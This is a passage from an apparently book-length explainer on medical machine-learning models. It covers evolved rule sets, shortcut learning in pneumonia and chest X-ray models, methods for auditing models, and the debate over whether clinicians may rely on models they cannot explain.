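EVOTER, built by Shahrzad and colleagues, evolves lists of if-then rules with a richer grammar, in which a condition can compare two findings, multiply them by constants, raise them to a power or refer to a measurement from several minutes earlier. The program rejects mutations that would create a contradiction, and counts how often each rule applies so it can discard the ones that never do.

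On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, EVOTER distinguished malignant from benign tumours with 98% accuracy, using only five conditions. A decision tree was equally accurate, and a random forest, which combines many trees, reached 99%. Shahrzad and colleagues count 127 decision points in the tree and 2,014 in the forest, but their counts for trees are doubtful. On another dataset they report 262,143 decision points for a single tree, which could not have needed more than about 7,200 because it had only about that many training records to split. A completely full tree of 18 levels would contain exactly 262,143 decision points, and one of seven levels would contain 127. EVOTER's five conditions are still very few, but its size advantage is probably less than it appears because the real trees were probably smaller.

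A harder task was to predict whether an intensive-care patient's blood pressure would fall dangerously low within 30 minutes, a sign of septic shock. Shahrzad and colleagues trained EVOTER on recordings from about 4,000 patients. It caught 96% of the cases but raised a false alarm for 39% of the other patients. Emergency physicians found the rules meaningful. The sample rule set has 16 rules and a default, and the program uses the first rule that fits. Rule 6 predicts normal pressure whenever the current average is below 97.53. Rule 7 makes the same prediction for patients who meet that condition and one more, so it is never used. Rule 3 makes rules 12 and 16 redundant in the same way. A reader who doesn't notice this will waste time on rules that have no effect.

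Shahrzad and colleagues compared rule sets with neural networks only on choosing treatments, not on diagnosis. The networks were small and had evolved weights, unlike deep networks trained in the usual way. For heart failure, the best rule sets had an average death rate of 10.8% and the best networks 10.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For diabetes, the rule sets did somewhat worse at both reducing readmissions (p = 0.0012) and improving how patients left hospital (p = 0.0327). Shahrzad and colleagues call the difference "barely significant", which is fair for how patients left hospital but not for readmissions, where a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 800 comparisons if the two methods were equally good.

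A separate model predicted all these outcomes, none of which happened to real patients, and its predictions could be far too optimistic. It predicted that under one diabetes rule set, 99% of patients would go home without being readmitted. In the hospital records, 78% went home and 60% avoided readmission.

The heart failure rules also show that simplified rules can still be hard to interpret. One set had 47 rules. Removing those that never applied to any of 300 patients left 29, of which about four applied to each patient. One remaining condition compares a patient's age with 0.97 times their platelet count. A physician can check whether this condition holds, but its meaning is hard to see.

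Even a short rule can mislead an expert. One of the diabetes rules prescribes the drug tolazamide if "aged 80 to 90" is at least 2.29 times "newborn admission", where each finding is 1 if true and 0 if false. This condition holds for everyone except newborns. For a 50-year-old, for example, both sides are 0. Yet a domain expert's plain-English version prescribes the drug if the admission *is* for a newborn, and the expert approved the whole set of rules as a meaningful treatment policy. The expert misread this rule even though it compares findings with each other, which Shahrzad and colleagues argue makes rules more compact and therefore easier to understand.

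### Are genetic algorithms opaque by nature?

Some models built by genetic algorithms are easy to read and others are not, depending on what kind of model the algorithm evolved and on the limits on the model's form and length. A physician could check the two-condition rules evolved by Bojarczuk and colleagues in seconds, but the evolved networks in the heart failure study are as hard to read as other networks of their size. Like decision trees learned from data, evolved models come without any recorded medical reason for their rules.

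Dong, Bi and colleagues (2026) apply genetic programming to medical images in *An enhanced genetic programming algorithm with new genetic operators*. A 2025 survey by Maurya, Kushwaha and Prakash concludes that classifiers built by genetic programming perform better than others in medicine. That conclusion is too strong for the evidence here, since C4.5 did better on the Wisconsin data and a random forest did at least as well as EVOTER on breast cancer. Bojarczuk and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that their system was better in general.

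A hospital considering an evolved model should ask to see the final rules with the useless code removed. It should then have two physicians independently apply the rules by hand to the same few patients and compare their answers with the program's output. This check would have exposed the mistake about newborns.

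## Finding out what an opaque model has learned

A model can predict accurately for new patients and still have learned something that would harm them. In the best-known example, which concerns pneumonia, researchers found the problem because they had trained readable models on the same kind of records used to train a neural network.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom physicians could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They trained eight models, including a neural network, on 9,847 of these patients to predict who would die in hospital, and tested them on the other 4,352. The models performed about equally well. When each model selected roughly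 30% of patients as likely survivors, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died.

One of the eight came from a program that learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example of a sensible rule, which classifies patients under 23 as low risk if their blood oxygen is above a certain level. But the program also learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

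Physicians consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. When the researchers asked physicians about the rule, they said it was probably a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner.

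The pattern was dangerous because, if the model classified patients with asthma as low risk, physicians might send them home without the treatment that had made their risk low. No one could detect this problem from the records because every patient in them had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they had to assume a patient very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. That assumption was probably false for patients with asthma.

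The rule was easy to spot and delete. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings, had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct the model by changing the weight on asthma. The neural network had about 600 weights and no separate rule about asthma to delete. Caruana and colleagues were certain that it had learned the pattern too, although they do not report testing this. They could have tested it by changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in some patients' records and checking whether the predicted risk fell.

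The researchers could also have retrained the network to remove the asthma problem, but they rejected the network because they didn't know what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. On the 14,199 records, choosing logistic regression instead lowered the AUC by only about 0.02. The gap was much larger on another pneumonia dataset, where logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77 and the network had 0.86.

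Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model, which has a separate graph for most findings, on the same 14,199 records. It showed the asthma pattern again and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains these patterns too. In the 1990s, a readable set of rules had revealed the dangerous asthma pattern, but nobody had noticed the other two.

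The 1997 paper does not mention the asthma rule, so the story of its discovery depends on the later account by Caruana, who worked on the original study. The pattern itself is well supported because the additive model found it in the original data. The explanation about intensive care is plausible but rests on the physicians' judgement.

Asthma does affect how dangerous pneumonia is, so it is not a shortcut in the strict sense. The pattern is also useful for some purposes. As Caruana points out, an insurer estimating how many patients will die under current care should take it into account.

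### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

A network trained on images can pick up information unrelated to the patient's body. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

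Its AUC was also much lower when measured separately within each training hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues then trained a network to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but covering the token would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per X-ray were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

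This showed that a pneumonia network *could* use the hospital as a shortcut. To find out whether it would, the researchers put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same in every group but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
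|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. Unequal rates improved its results at the training hospitals but worsened its results in Indiana. A buyer who saw only the results from the training hospitals would have chosen the network that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they include only 39 pneumonia cases, but the drop from 0.899 to 0.641 is too large to be explained by chance.

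A model trained and used at a single hospital can still learn this kind of shortcut. Another network identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

### Markings, shoulders and surgical ink

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. The networks could then use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost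 half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

To find out what the networks were using, researchers swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of these swaps had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, where they tended to appear in positive ones, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700. These figures come from individual X-rays, so they don't show how much the cues mattered on average.

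*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* describes an even clearer failure in a network that had to distinguish COVID-19 from normal X-rays. When the normal X-rays came from a database it had not trained on, its sensitivity was 96% but its specificity was 0%, meaning it labelled every normal X-ray as COVID-19.

Skin images have a similar problem. Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with surgical ink, so a network may learn to treat the ink as a sign of melanoma. Winkler and colleagues described this in 2019, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists surgical markings among the known causes of shortcut learning. It also warns that networks can use cues that people cannot see.

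Recent work has found less obvious shortcuts. Experiments with artificially modified chest X-rays in *RoentMod* (2025) suggest that state-of-the-art networks trained to detect many conditions at once may use one condition as a stand-in for another that often occurs with it. *MedQA-MM* (2026) audits multiple-choice medical questions that come with an image. The wording or answer options can sometimes give away the correct answer, so a model may score well without using the image.

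### How to audit a model for shortcuts

A hospital that can run the model on its own cases can do the first three checks below by itself. The other two usually need the developer's help.

The hospital should start by testing the model on its own patients, or on patients from several places that did not supply training data. This can reveal an unsuspected failure but not its cause. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Prototype Learning* that performance may also fall because the patients or the equipment differ. The test can also miss a shortcut that works everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which physicians often treat with a chest drain. A network that detects the drain may do well at every hospital but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

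The next check is to compare results between subgroups, such as patients with and without a drain. Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung and 80 of them already have a drain. If the model detects 76 of those 80 but only 8 of the other 20, its overall sensitivity is 84%, but its sensitivity for the patients who still need a diagnosis is 40%. Comparisons by age, sex and skin colour matter too. *12 Plagues of AI in Healthcare* (Doyen and Dadario, 2022) warns that a model can do well on a sample as a whole and fail for some groups within it. Subgroup checks work only if somebody has recorded the relevant characteristic and each group is large enough. At Mount Sinai, the researchers noticed the differences between the departments' X-rays only when they looked through the images by hand.

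If the auditors suspect a particular cue, they can remove it from some cases, insert it into others and see whether the output changes. They should also make random edits of the same size for comparison, as DeGrave and colleagues did, because any edit may disturb a network. This test gives the most direct evidence that the model uses the cue. But it covers only cues that somebody has thought of, and removing one cue may leave others that carry the same information, as with the metal tokens.

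Auditors with access to the training images can also black out the lungs and train a new network on the background alone. If this network still predicts the disease much better than chance, the background probably contains a shortcut, though it may also contain real signs of illness. This check shows only that a shortcut is available, so the auditors must then find out whether the original model uses it. The check also misses shortcuts inside the lungs, such as differences in sharpness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for these by training networks to respond to one cue each. These networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one COVID-19 dataset, but not in three others that medical professionals had curated.

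Finally, clinicians should review what the model appears to use, judging by its rules or a separate explanation such as a heatmap. They may recognise a problem that nobody had thought to test for, as happened with asthma. But they can miss one, like the expert who misread the evolved diabetes rule about newborns. They also can't recognise a cue that is invisible to people, and a separate explanation may misrepresent what the model computes.

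*MedQA-MM* treats a suspected shortcut as unconfirmed until further tests support it. It checks whether a model can still answer without the image, then edits out the suspected cue and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Experts then judge whether the edited question is still medically valid. Expert review is a good precaution in other audits too, because the same cue may be a shortcut in one case and real evidence in another.

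### Is testing at other hospitals enough?

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that these models should be explained before they are used on patients. One reply is that testing on outside data catches shortcuts without any explanation. Their own study partly supports this, since the networks' performance fell sharply on the Spanish X-rays before anyone looked at a heatmap. Zech and colleagues also found their problem by comparing results across hospitals.

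But testing on records from more hospitals would probably not have revealed the asthma problem. The pattern appeared in data from 78 hospitals, and it would appear wherever physicians treat patients with asthma more aggressively. DeGrave and colleagues raise a similar concern about X-rays. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex at all the hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test.

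Better outside testing could close some of this gap. Ambrosino and colleagues planned to evaluate their model on patients treated at home as well as in hospital. The home group might still have included few patients with asthma, because physicians considered them high risk. Cooper and colleagues suggested a trial in which only some physicians would have access to the model. This could have revealed the harm, but only after some patients with asthma who should have been in hospital had gone home.

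Outside testing should therefore come first, because it can catch failures nobody has thought of, including many that are not shortcuts. But it is not enough when the available records leave out relevant patients or treatment decisions, as they did for pneumonia. Somebody then needs to examine what the model has learned before physicians use it.

Developers can sometimes find out what an opaque model has learned without explaining the model itself. In the pneumonia study, the warning came from a different model trained on the same kind of records. Developers who work with named findings such as age and asthma can also train a second model and have physicians check it for patterns that reflect past treatment. This is much harder with images, where the inputs are only pixels.

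## Deciding whether physicians may rely on a model they cannot explain

Philosophers, physicians and computer scientists disagree about whether a physician may act on a model's diagnosis when nobody knows why the model reached it, even if the model has done well at several hospitals and shows no sign of using shortcuts. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on this dispute, published in 25 journals over six years. They sorted the arguments into nine themes, including consent, trust, justice and liability, and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards either side. They conclude that physicians do not need explanations as long as a person makes the final decision.

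### The Validation View and the Explanation View

Holm (2023) describes the two main positions in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the Validation View, a physician is justified in using an opaque model's output if the model has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she has a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the model produced the output. The views conflict over models that have a good test record but come without explanations. Holm thinks the record may sometimes be enough, but not when physician and patient have to decide together what to do.

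The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors give explanation a more basic role. For AI, they add "explicability" to the four traditional principles of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. According to Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, explicability requires both that people can understand how a system works and that there is accountability. They also report a reply by Scott Robbins, who accepts that explanations can be useful but denies that every medical decision needs one. He points out that physicians prescribe some drugs knowing that they work but not how.

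### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, also a philosopher, made the best-known case for relying on validation. As Chan recounts in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), London points out that physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. Physicians had good evidence that these drugs helped patients. London thinks similar evidence should be enough for physicians to rely on a diagnostic model.

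London adds that a convincing theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. He therefore warns against choosing a less accurate model just because people can understand it. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence of some offsetting benefit.

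*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) argues that an accurate output helps a patient only if the physician uses it well, and that physicians may ignore or misread a model they don't understand. A less accurate model that they do understand could therefore save more lives. This depends on how physicians behave, so it needs evidence from practice, and it may hold for some models but not others.

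London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia models that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. He objects only to using that association for a decision that nobody had tested, such as whom to send home. London would allow hospitals to use a model only for the decisions for which it has been validated. This rule is sound, but Lunde's survey suggests that very few models meet it if validation requires showing that patients do better.

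Grote objects that a drug's effect carries over from one hospital to another much better than a model's accuracy does. A model may fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras, patients or labelling methods differ. His example is a network for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. He acknowledges that philosophers of science also dispute how far drug trial results carry over.

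Blackman and Veerapen reply that when a model works in one hospital but fails in another, the failure reflects the quality of the model and its training data. They argue that disclosing how the model was built would reveal such weaknesses, while explaining its outputs would not. Explanations would not have helped the Thai hospital, where the problem was poor lighting. But Grote's objection still weakens the comparison with drugs, because one good trial may justify prescribing lithium in many hospitals, while a model may need a new test in each.

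Chan raises a different objection, that when an opaque model recommends a treatment, the physician doesn't know which facts about the patient counted most. A physician who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. She knows that the patient has unstable moods, what share of trial participants the drug helped, and whether those participants resembled her patient in age and sex.

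Blackman and Veerapen answer that a physician who can't explain a model can still compare her patient with the people in its training data. Chan had anticipated this answer, arguing that even if the physician knows the ages of the people in the training data, she can't tell whether age influenced the output.

The difference Chan describes matters when one of the facts turns out to be wrong. Suppose a laboratory mixes up two patients' kidney tests. A physician who prescribed lithium partly because the kidneys looked healthy will know she has to reconsider. If she had followed an opaque model, she would not know whether the wrong result had affected its output. She could find out by running the model again with the correct result, but only if she knew about the mistake. An explanation that named the kidney test might have led her to check it.

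### Reliability without transparency

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) support the Validation View with a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism. On this theory, people are justified in believing a model's output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if they don't understand that process.

The theory relies on four kinds of evidence:

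- Developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with real-world data.
- They check that a result does not depend on some quirk of the model.
- The methods behind the model have a record of success or failure elsewhere.
- Experts in the field judge the model and its results.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can replace this evidence. If a program draws a heatmap to explain a network, the physician needs a reason to believe the heatmap, and the program may be as hard to follow as the network. This is a good argument against accepting explanations on trust, but it does not show that they cannot be tested. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency, which they first say their theory does not require and later call necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a model is reliable.

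Grote objects that the theory is too vague to apply. It sets no minimum accuracy or robustness for a medical model. Its formal definition only compares a reliable process with an unreliable one that is right by luck, so a model slightly better than a very poor predecessor might count as reliable.

Durán and Jongsma think a physician who trusts a model's output must still decide what to do. Suppose a reliable model detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. One physician gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, though both trust the output and put safety first. Holm makes a similar point about a patient who would refuse an effective treatment because it would end an activity she values. These cases show why physicians should not follow outputs automatically, but they are not arguments for explanations,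 because the two physicians treating the baby could still disagree if they knew exactly how the model had arrived at the risk.

### MRI scanners and clinical guidelines

The computer scientist Regina Barzilay calls the black box problem "a myth" in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*. She says that methods for interpreting networks already exist, and that physicians don't need to understand how a system decides in order to use it. They already use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) without really understanding how it works.

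Blackman and Veerapen mostly agree with Barzilay's conclusion but reject the comparison, because the radiologists who interpret MRI scans understand the physics, even if the physicians who read their reports do not. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about X-ray machines in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Only specialists may operate these machines, because someone has to control what can go wrong.

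Another difference is that a scanner produces an image that a radiologist still has to interpret, while a diagnostic model supplies the interpretation. If a patient moves during the scan, the radiologist can often see the blur, but can't tell from a probability of 80% alone whether the model has misread the image.

Blackman and Veerapen prefer to compare opaque models with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet physicians take them into account without following them blindly. The comparison describes well how physicians should treat a model's advice, but it defends opacity less well, because experts can usually give reasons that other experts can dispute.

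In the Undark article, the physician Isaac Kohane worries more about error rates than about opacity. He says nobody really knows how often the new models are wrong over time. He would accept using them as black boxes if they were reliable enough.

### Why testing and explaining are not alternatives

Cinà and colleagues think the dispute presents a false choice between testing a model and explaining it. Every medical model needs thorough testing, whether or not anyone can explain it. Whether it also needs an explanation depends on its use. A program that speeds up scan reconstruction may not need one, but a program that predicts complications might if physicians are supposed to evaluate the reasons for its predictions.

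They also argue that explanations can make testing more efficient. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something medically absurd, developers can discard the model before starting a trial. This would have been useful with the X-ray networks that relied on the hospital's markings. But developers might also discard a good model because it uses a real sign of disease that physicians don't yet know about.

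Cinà and colleagues worry more broadly about losing human control over a technology that can spread quickly to many patients. A physician who sees reasons for each output may notice a fault that the original tests missed. They concede that explanations can be wrong and that users can misinterpret them, so this protection depends on good methods and training.

Cinà and colleagues are closer to Blackman and Veerapen than the titles of their papers suggest. Cinà and colleagues mainly argue that explanations are *useful*, while Blackman and Veerapen deny that they are *necessary*, so both could be right about the same model.

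### What a few percentage points are worth

An invented example illustrates the stakes of London's argument. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and a hospital can choose between an opaque model and a readable one. For simplicity, both models have a specificity of 80%. The example assumes that the readable model is less accurate, although it is disputed whether readable models are less accurate in general.

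| Model | Sensitivity | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque, where developers tested it | 95% | 5 |
| Readable, where developers tested it | 90% | 10 |
| Opaque, at a new hospital | 85% | 15 |

At the site where the developers tested the models, the readable model misses five more ill patients than the opaque one. London would ask how its readability benefits those five patients. At the new hospital, the opaque model misses five more ill patients than the readable model would if the readable model kept its sensitivity of 90%, which it might not. Being able to follow how a model works doesn't ensure that it does well on the hospital's own patients, so the new hospital has to test both.

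A small test may not be enough. In a test on 200 patients, only about 20 would be ill. If the model detected 17 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. If it detected 85 of 100 ill patients, the range would narrow to between 77% and 91%, and the hospital could be fairly sure that the model was doing worse than its developers had reported.

The table also leaves out the physician. Suppose she could catch six of the readable model's ten misses by reading its rules, but none of the opaque model's five. The readable model would then leave four patients undiagnosed, and the opaque model five. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard have this kind of benefit in mind. The benefit is far from certain, since Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

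### When the physician and the model disagree

Suppose a physician examines a patient and estimates a 2% chance of disease, but the opaque model flags the patient. Blackman and Veerapen quote the claim that such a physician may be in a "rationally irresolvable situation". She knows her own reasons but has none from the model to weigh against them.

She can, however, treat the flag like any other test result, without knowing why the model flagged the patient. The model flags 95% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, so an ill patient is 4.75 times as likely to be flagged as a healthy one. Before the flag, the odds that the patient was ill were 2 to 98. Multiplying the 2 by 4.75 gives odds of 9.5 to 98, or a probability of about 9%. That might justify another blood test but not an operation.

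The calculation assumes that the flag is as informative for this patient as for patients in general, which may not be true. She may have chosen 2% because his X-ray looked clear, and the model worked from the same X-ray. Among patients whose X-rays look clear to a physician, most of the model's flags might be false alarms, or the model might be unusually good at finding disease that physicians overlook. An explanation could help by showing whether the model had responded to something she had already considered.

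The hospital could also answer this without an explanation, by following up past cases where physicians and the model disagreed. If the model had flagged 200 patients whom physicians considered healthy, and 40 of them proved to be ill, the next such patient would have about a 20% chance of being ill. Few developers could calculate this figure from an ordinary validation study, because it requires the physicians' judgements as well as the model's.

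When a physician disagrees with the model, Chan suggests that she ask a colleague. If she still disagrees, he thinks she may follow her own judgement, or tell the patient about the disagreement and let him decide. This is reasonable when the two are about equally accurate, as Grote says of a model that acts as a second reader of mammograms. It is harder to defend when the model is much better than any physician, for instance at predicting kidney failure from hundreds of entries in a patient's record. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI systems come to surpass physicians, physicians will have at least an initial duty to align their verdicts with those of the systems.

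### Whether patients can give informed consent

Chan argues that physicians owe an explanation of a diagnosis to patients who ask for one. An explanation can help a patient who doubts bad news accept it and start treatment. Giving one also respects her dignity as someone entitled to understand what is happening to her. He cites the American Medical Association's code of ethics, which gives patients a right to have their questions answered, and a study in which patients whose physicians answered all their questions were more likely to keep to their treatment.

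Opponents reply that informed consent has never required patients to know how a treatment works, only what its risks and benefits are. Blackman and Veerapen extend this reply to diagnosis. Physicians call some diseases "idiopathic", meaning nobody knows the cause, and make other diagnoses by ruling out the alternatives. Patients consent to treatment in both situations, and Blackman and Veerapen suspect critics apply a double standard to AI.

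Relying on an opaque model is only partly like relying on a physician who diagnoses by exclusion. The physician can list the diseases she considered and the tests that ruled them out, so the patient can ask whether one of those tests might have been wrong. With an opaque model, the patient may have no similar steps to question.

How much the missing explanation matters depends on what the patient is consenting to. In the invented example, the opaque model flags 275 people, of whom 95 are ill. The physician can tell a flagged patient that about one in three people the model flags has the disease, that nobody knows exactly why it flagged her, and that a biopsy would show whether she has it. This gives the patient enough information to accept or refuse the biopsy.

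Holm takes a much harder case from Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her physician can describe the side effects but can't say why the system rates this operation above less drastic ones. Holm thinks she and her physician therefore can't properly deliberate about the choice. He is right that a good average record is a poor basis for this conversation, since the woman needs to know why a smaller operation would be worse in her case. But the physician may be able to tell her that from trials and her pathology report, without explaining the system.

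Some critics also worry that a system might rank treatments by how long patients live even when a patient cares more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma reply that this problem comes from offering too little choice, not from opacity. They want systems to list several suitable treatments, with the risks of each, so that physician and patient can choose among them. Such a list would help only if somebody disclosed what the ranking was meant to achieve.

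Some patients may not mind if a model is opaque. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard mention a citizens' jury whose members were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other areas. That is a reason not to force explanations on every patient, but it doesn't help a physician whose patient asks for one.

### Who answers for an error

Critics fear that there will be a "responsibility gap" when an opaque model contributes to a wrong diagnosis. It may seem unfair to blame either the physician, who could not understand the output, or the developer, who never saw the patient. Durán and Jongsma reply that physicians already answer for mistakes made with MRI scanners and other machines they do not fully understand, because they have enough control over how they use these machines.

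A physician can be responsible for relying on a model that nobody can explain, whether or not the MRI comparison holds. Suppose developers tested a model only on adults and a physician used it on a child. She would be responsible for that choice even if nobody could say why the model misdiagnosed the child.

Blackman and Veerapen would judge a physician by how she reached her decision, not by its outcome. Even when the opaque model performs as claimed, it misses five ill patients in every 1,000. A physician who considered its output along with the symptoms and other tests may have done nothing wrong in any of those five cases.

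Others fear that physicians will be blamed whether they follow the model or reject it. A physician who follows a wrong output can't show why it seemed reasonable, and if she rejects a correct one, the patient may ask why she ignored a system with a better record than hers. She may therefore follow every output to avoid blame. An explanation would not always protect her. If she accepted a pneumonia diagnosis when the heatmap highlighted only a mark in the corner of the X-ray, she would have less excuse than if she had seen no heatmap.

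After an injury, investigators may need the model's parameters, training data and test results more than an explanation of the single output. Blackman and Veerapen quote the view that expert witnesses would want this information, which could show whether the developer ignored a known weakness or the hospital skipped a local test. It seems fairest to hold the developer and the hospital responsible for the errors each could have prevented, rather than blame the physician for everything because she was the last person involved.

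### When advice becomes a decision

Blackman and Veerapen argue that many people who call for explainable models confuse unexplained advice with automated decisions. They accept that there is a compelling case against opaque systems that make diagnoses alone, which would leave patients with nobody to question. But a patient can question a physician who weighs the model's output along with everything else she knows.

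The charge is fair against some arguments, but the distinction is not always clear in practice. Rueda and colleagues discuss using AI to decide who receives a donated liver. They accept that accurate predictions help a scarce organ do the most good, but think that fairness also requires reasons that patients can examine. Blackman and Veerapen answer that the person making the decision can supply those reasons. But if that person mostly follows the model's ranking, the only reason they can honestly give a patient may be that the model ranked somebody else higher.

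A system built to help emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen recognise cardiac arrest raises the same difficulty. In cardiac arrest, the heart stops beating, and survival becomes unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes how a deep network turned each call into text and another program classified the text as a likely cardiac arrest or not. Dispatchers saw an alert but no reasons for it.

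*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* tested a system on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests. The system detected 84.1% of the arrests, while the dispatchers who took the calls had recognised 72.5%. Its median recognition time was 44 seconds, against 54 for the dispatchers. But only 20.9% of its alerts were correct, compared with 33.0% of the dispatchers' suspicions. These figures imply that the system found about 106 more arrests than the dispatchers and raised roughly 1,600 more false alarms.

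*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial on live calls from September 2018 to the end of 2019. When the machine-learning system flagged a possible arrest, the trial randomly assigned whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers who saw alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who saw none.

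Amann, Vetter and colleagues examined the case in *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), through a series of workshops that included two of the system's initiators. They report that dispatchers knew how well the system had performed but rarely acted adequately on its alerts. They suggest that the dispatchers did not trust it, partly because it gave no reasons and partly because it raised so many false alarms. Nobody has separated these two causes. When about four alerts in five are false, dispatchers might learn to ignore them even if each came with a good explanation.

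Amann and colleagues use a German ethics committee's distinction between systems that support a decision, systems that drive it by leaving people little room to choose, and systems that make it alone. They place the Copenhagen system closest to the second category. A dispatcher who has seconds to decide and gets no reasons for an alert can only comply or refuse, yet she remains responsible for the result. So Blackman and Veerapen's distinction between advice and automation may not protect patients much in an emergency, even when a person is formally in charge.

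This somewhat understates what dispatchers could do. Under the protocol, they were to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. This is an independent but imperfect check, because callers may mistake a dying person's gasps for breathing. Amann and colleagues propose, but did not test, highlighting the words in the call that most affected the alert. The highlights might help a dispatcher notice a phrase she had dismissed, but they would also take time to read.

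### What should decide the matter

Amann et al. and Cinà et al. both conclude that the need for an explanation must be judged case by case. Four conditions matter most.

The first thing to examine is how well the model was validated, because a convincing explanation does not make up for weak validation. A hospital needs results for patients like its own and for the decision it faces. The Copenhagen system did well on recordings, but the trial came closer to what matters by testing how dispatchers performed with its help.

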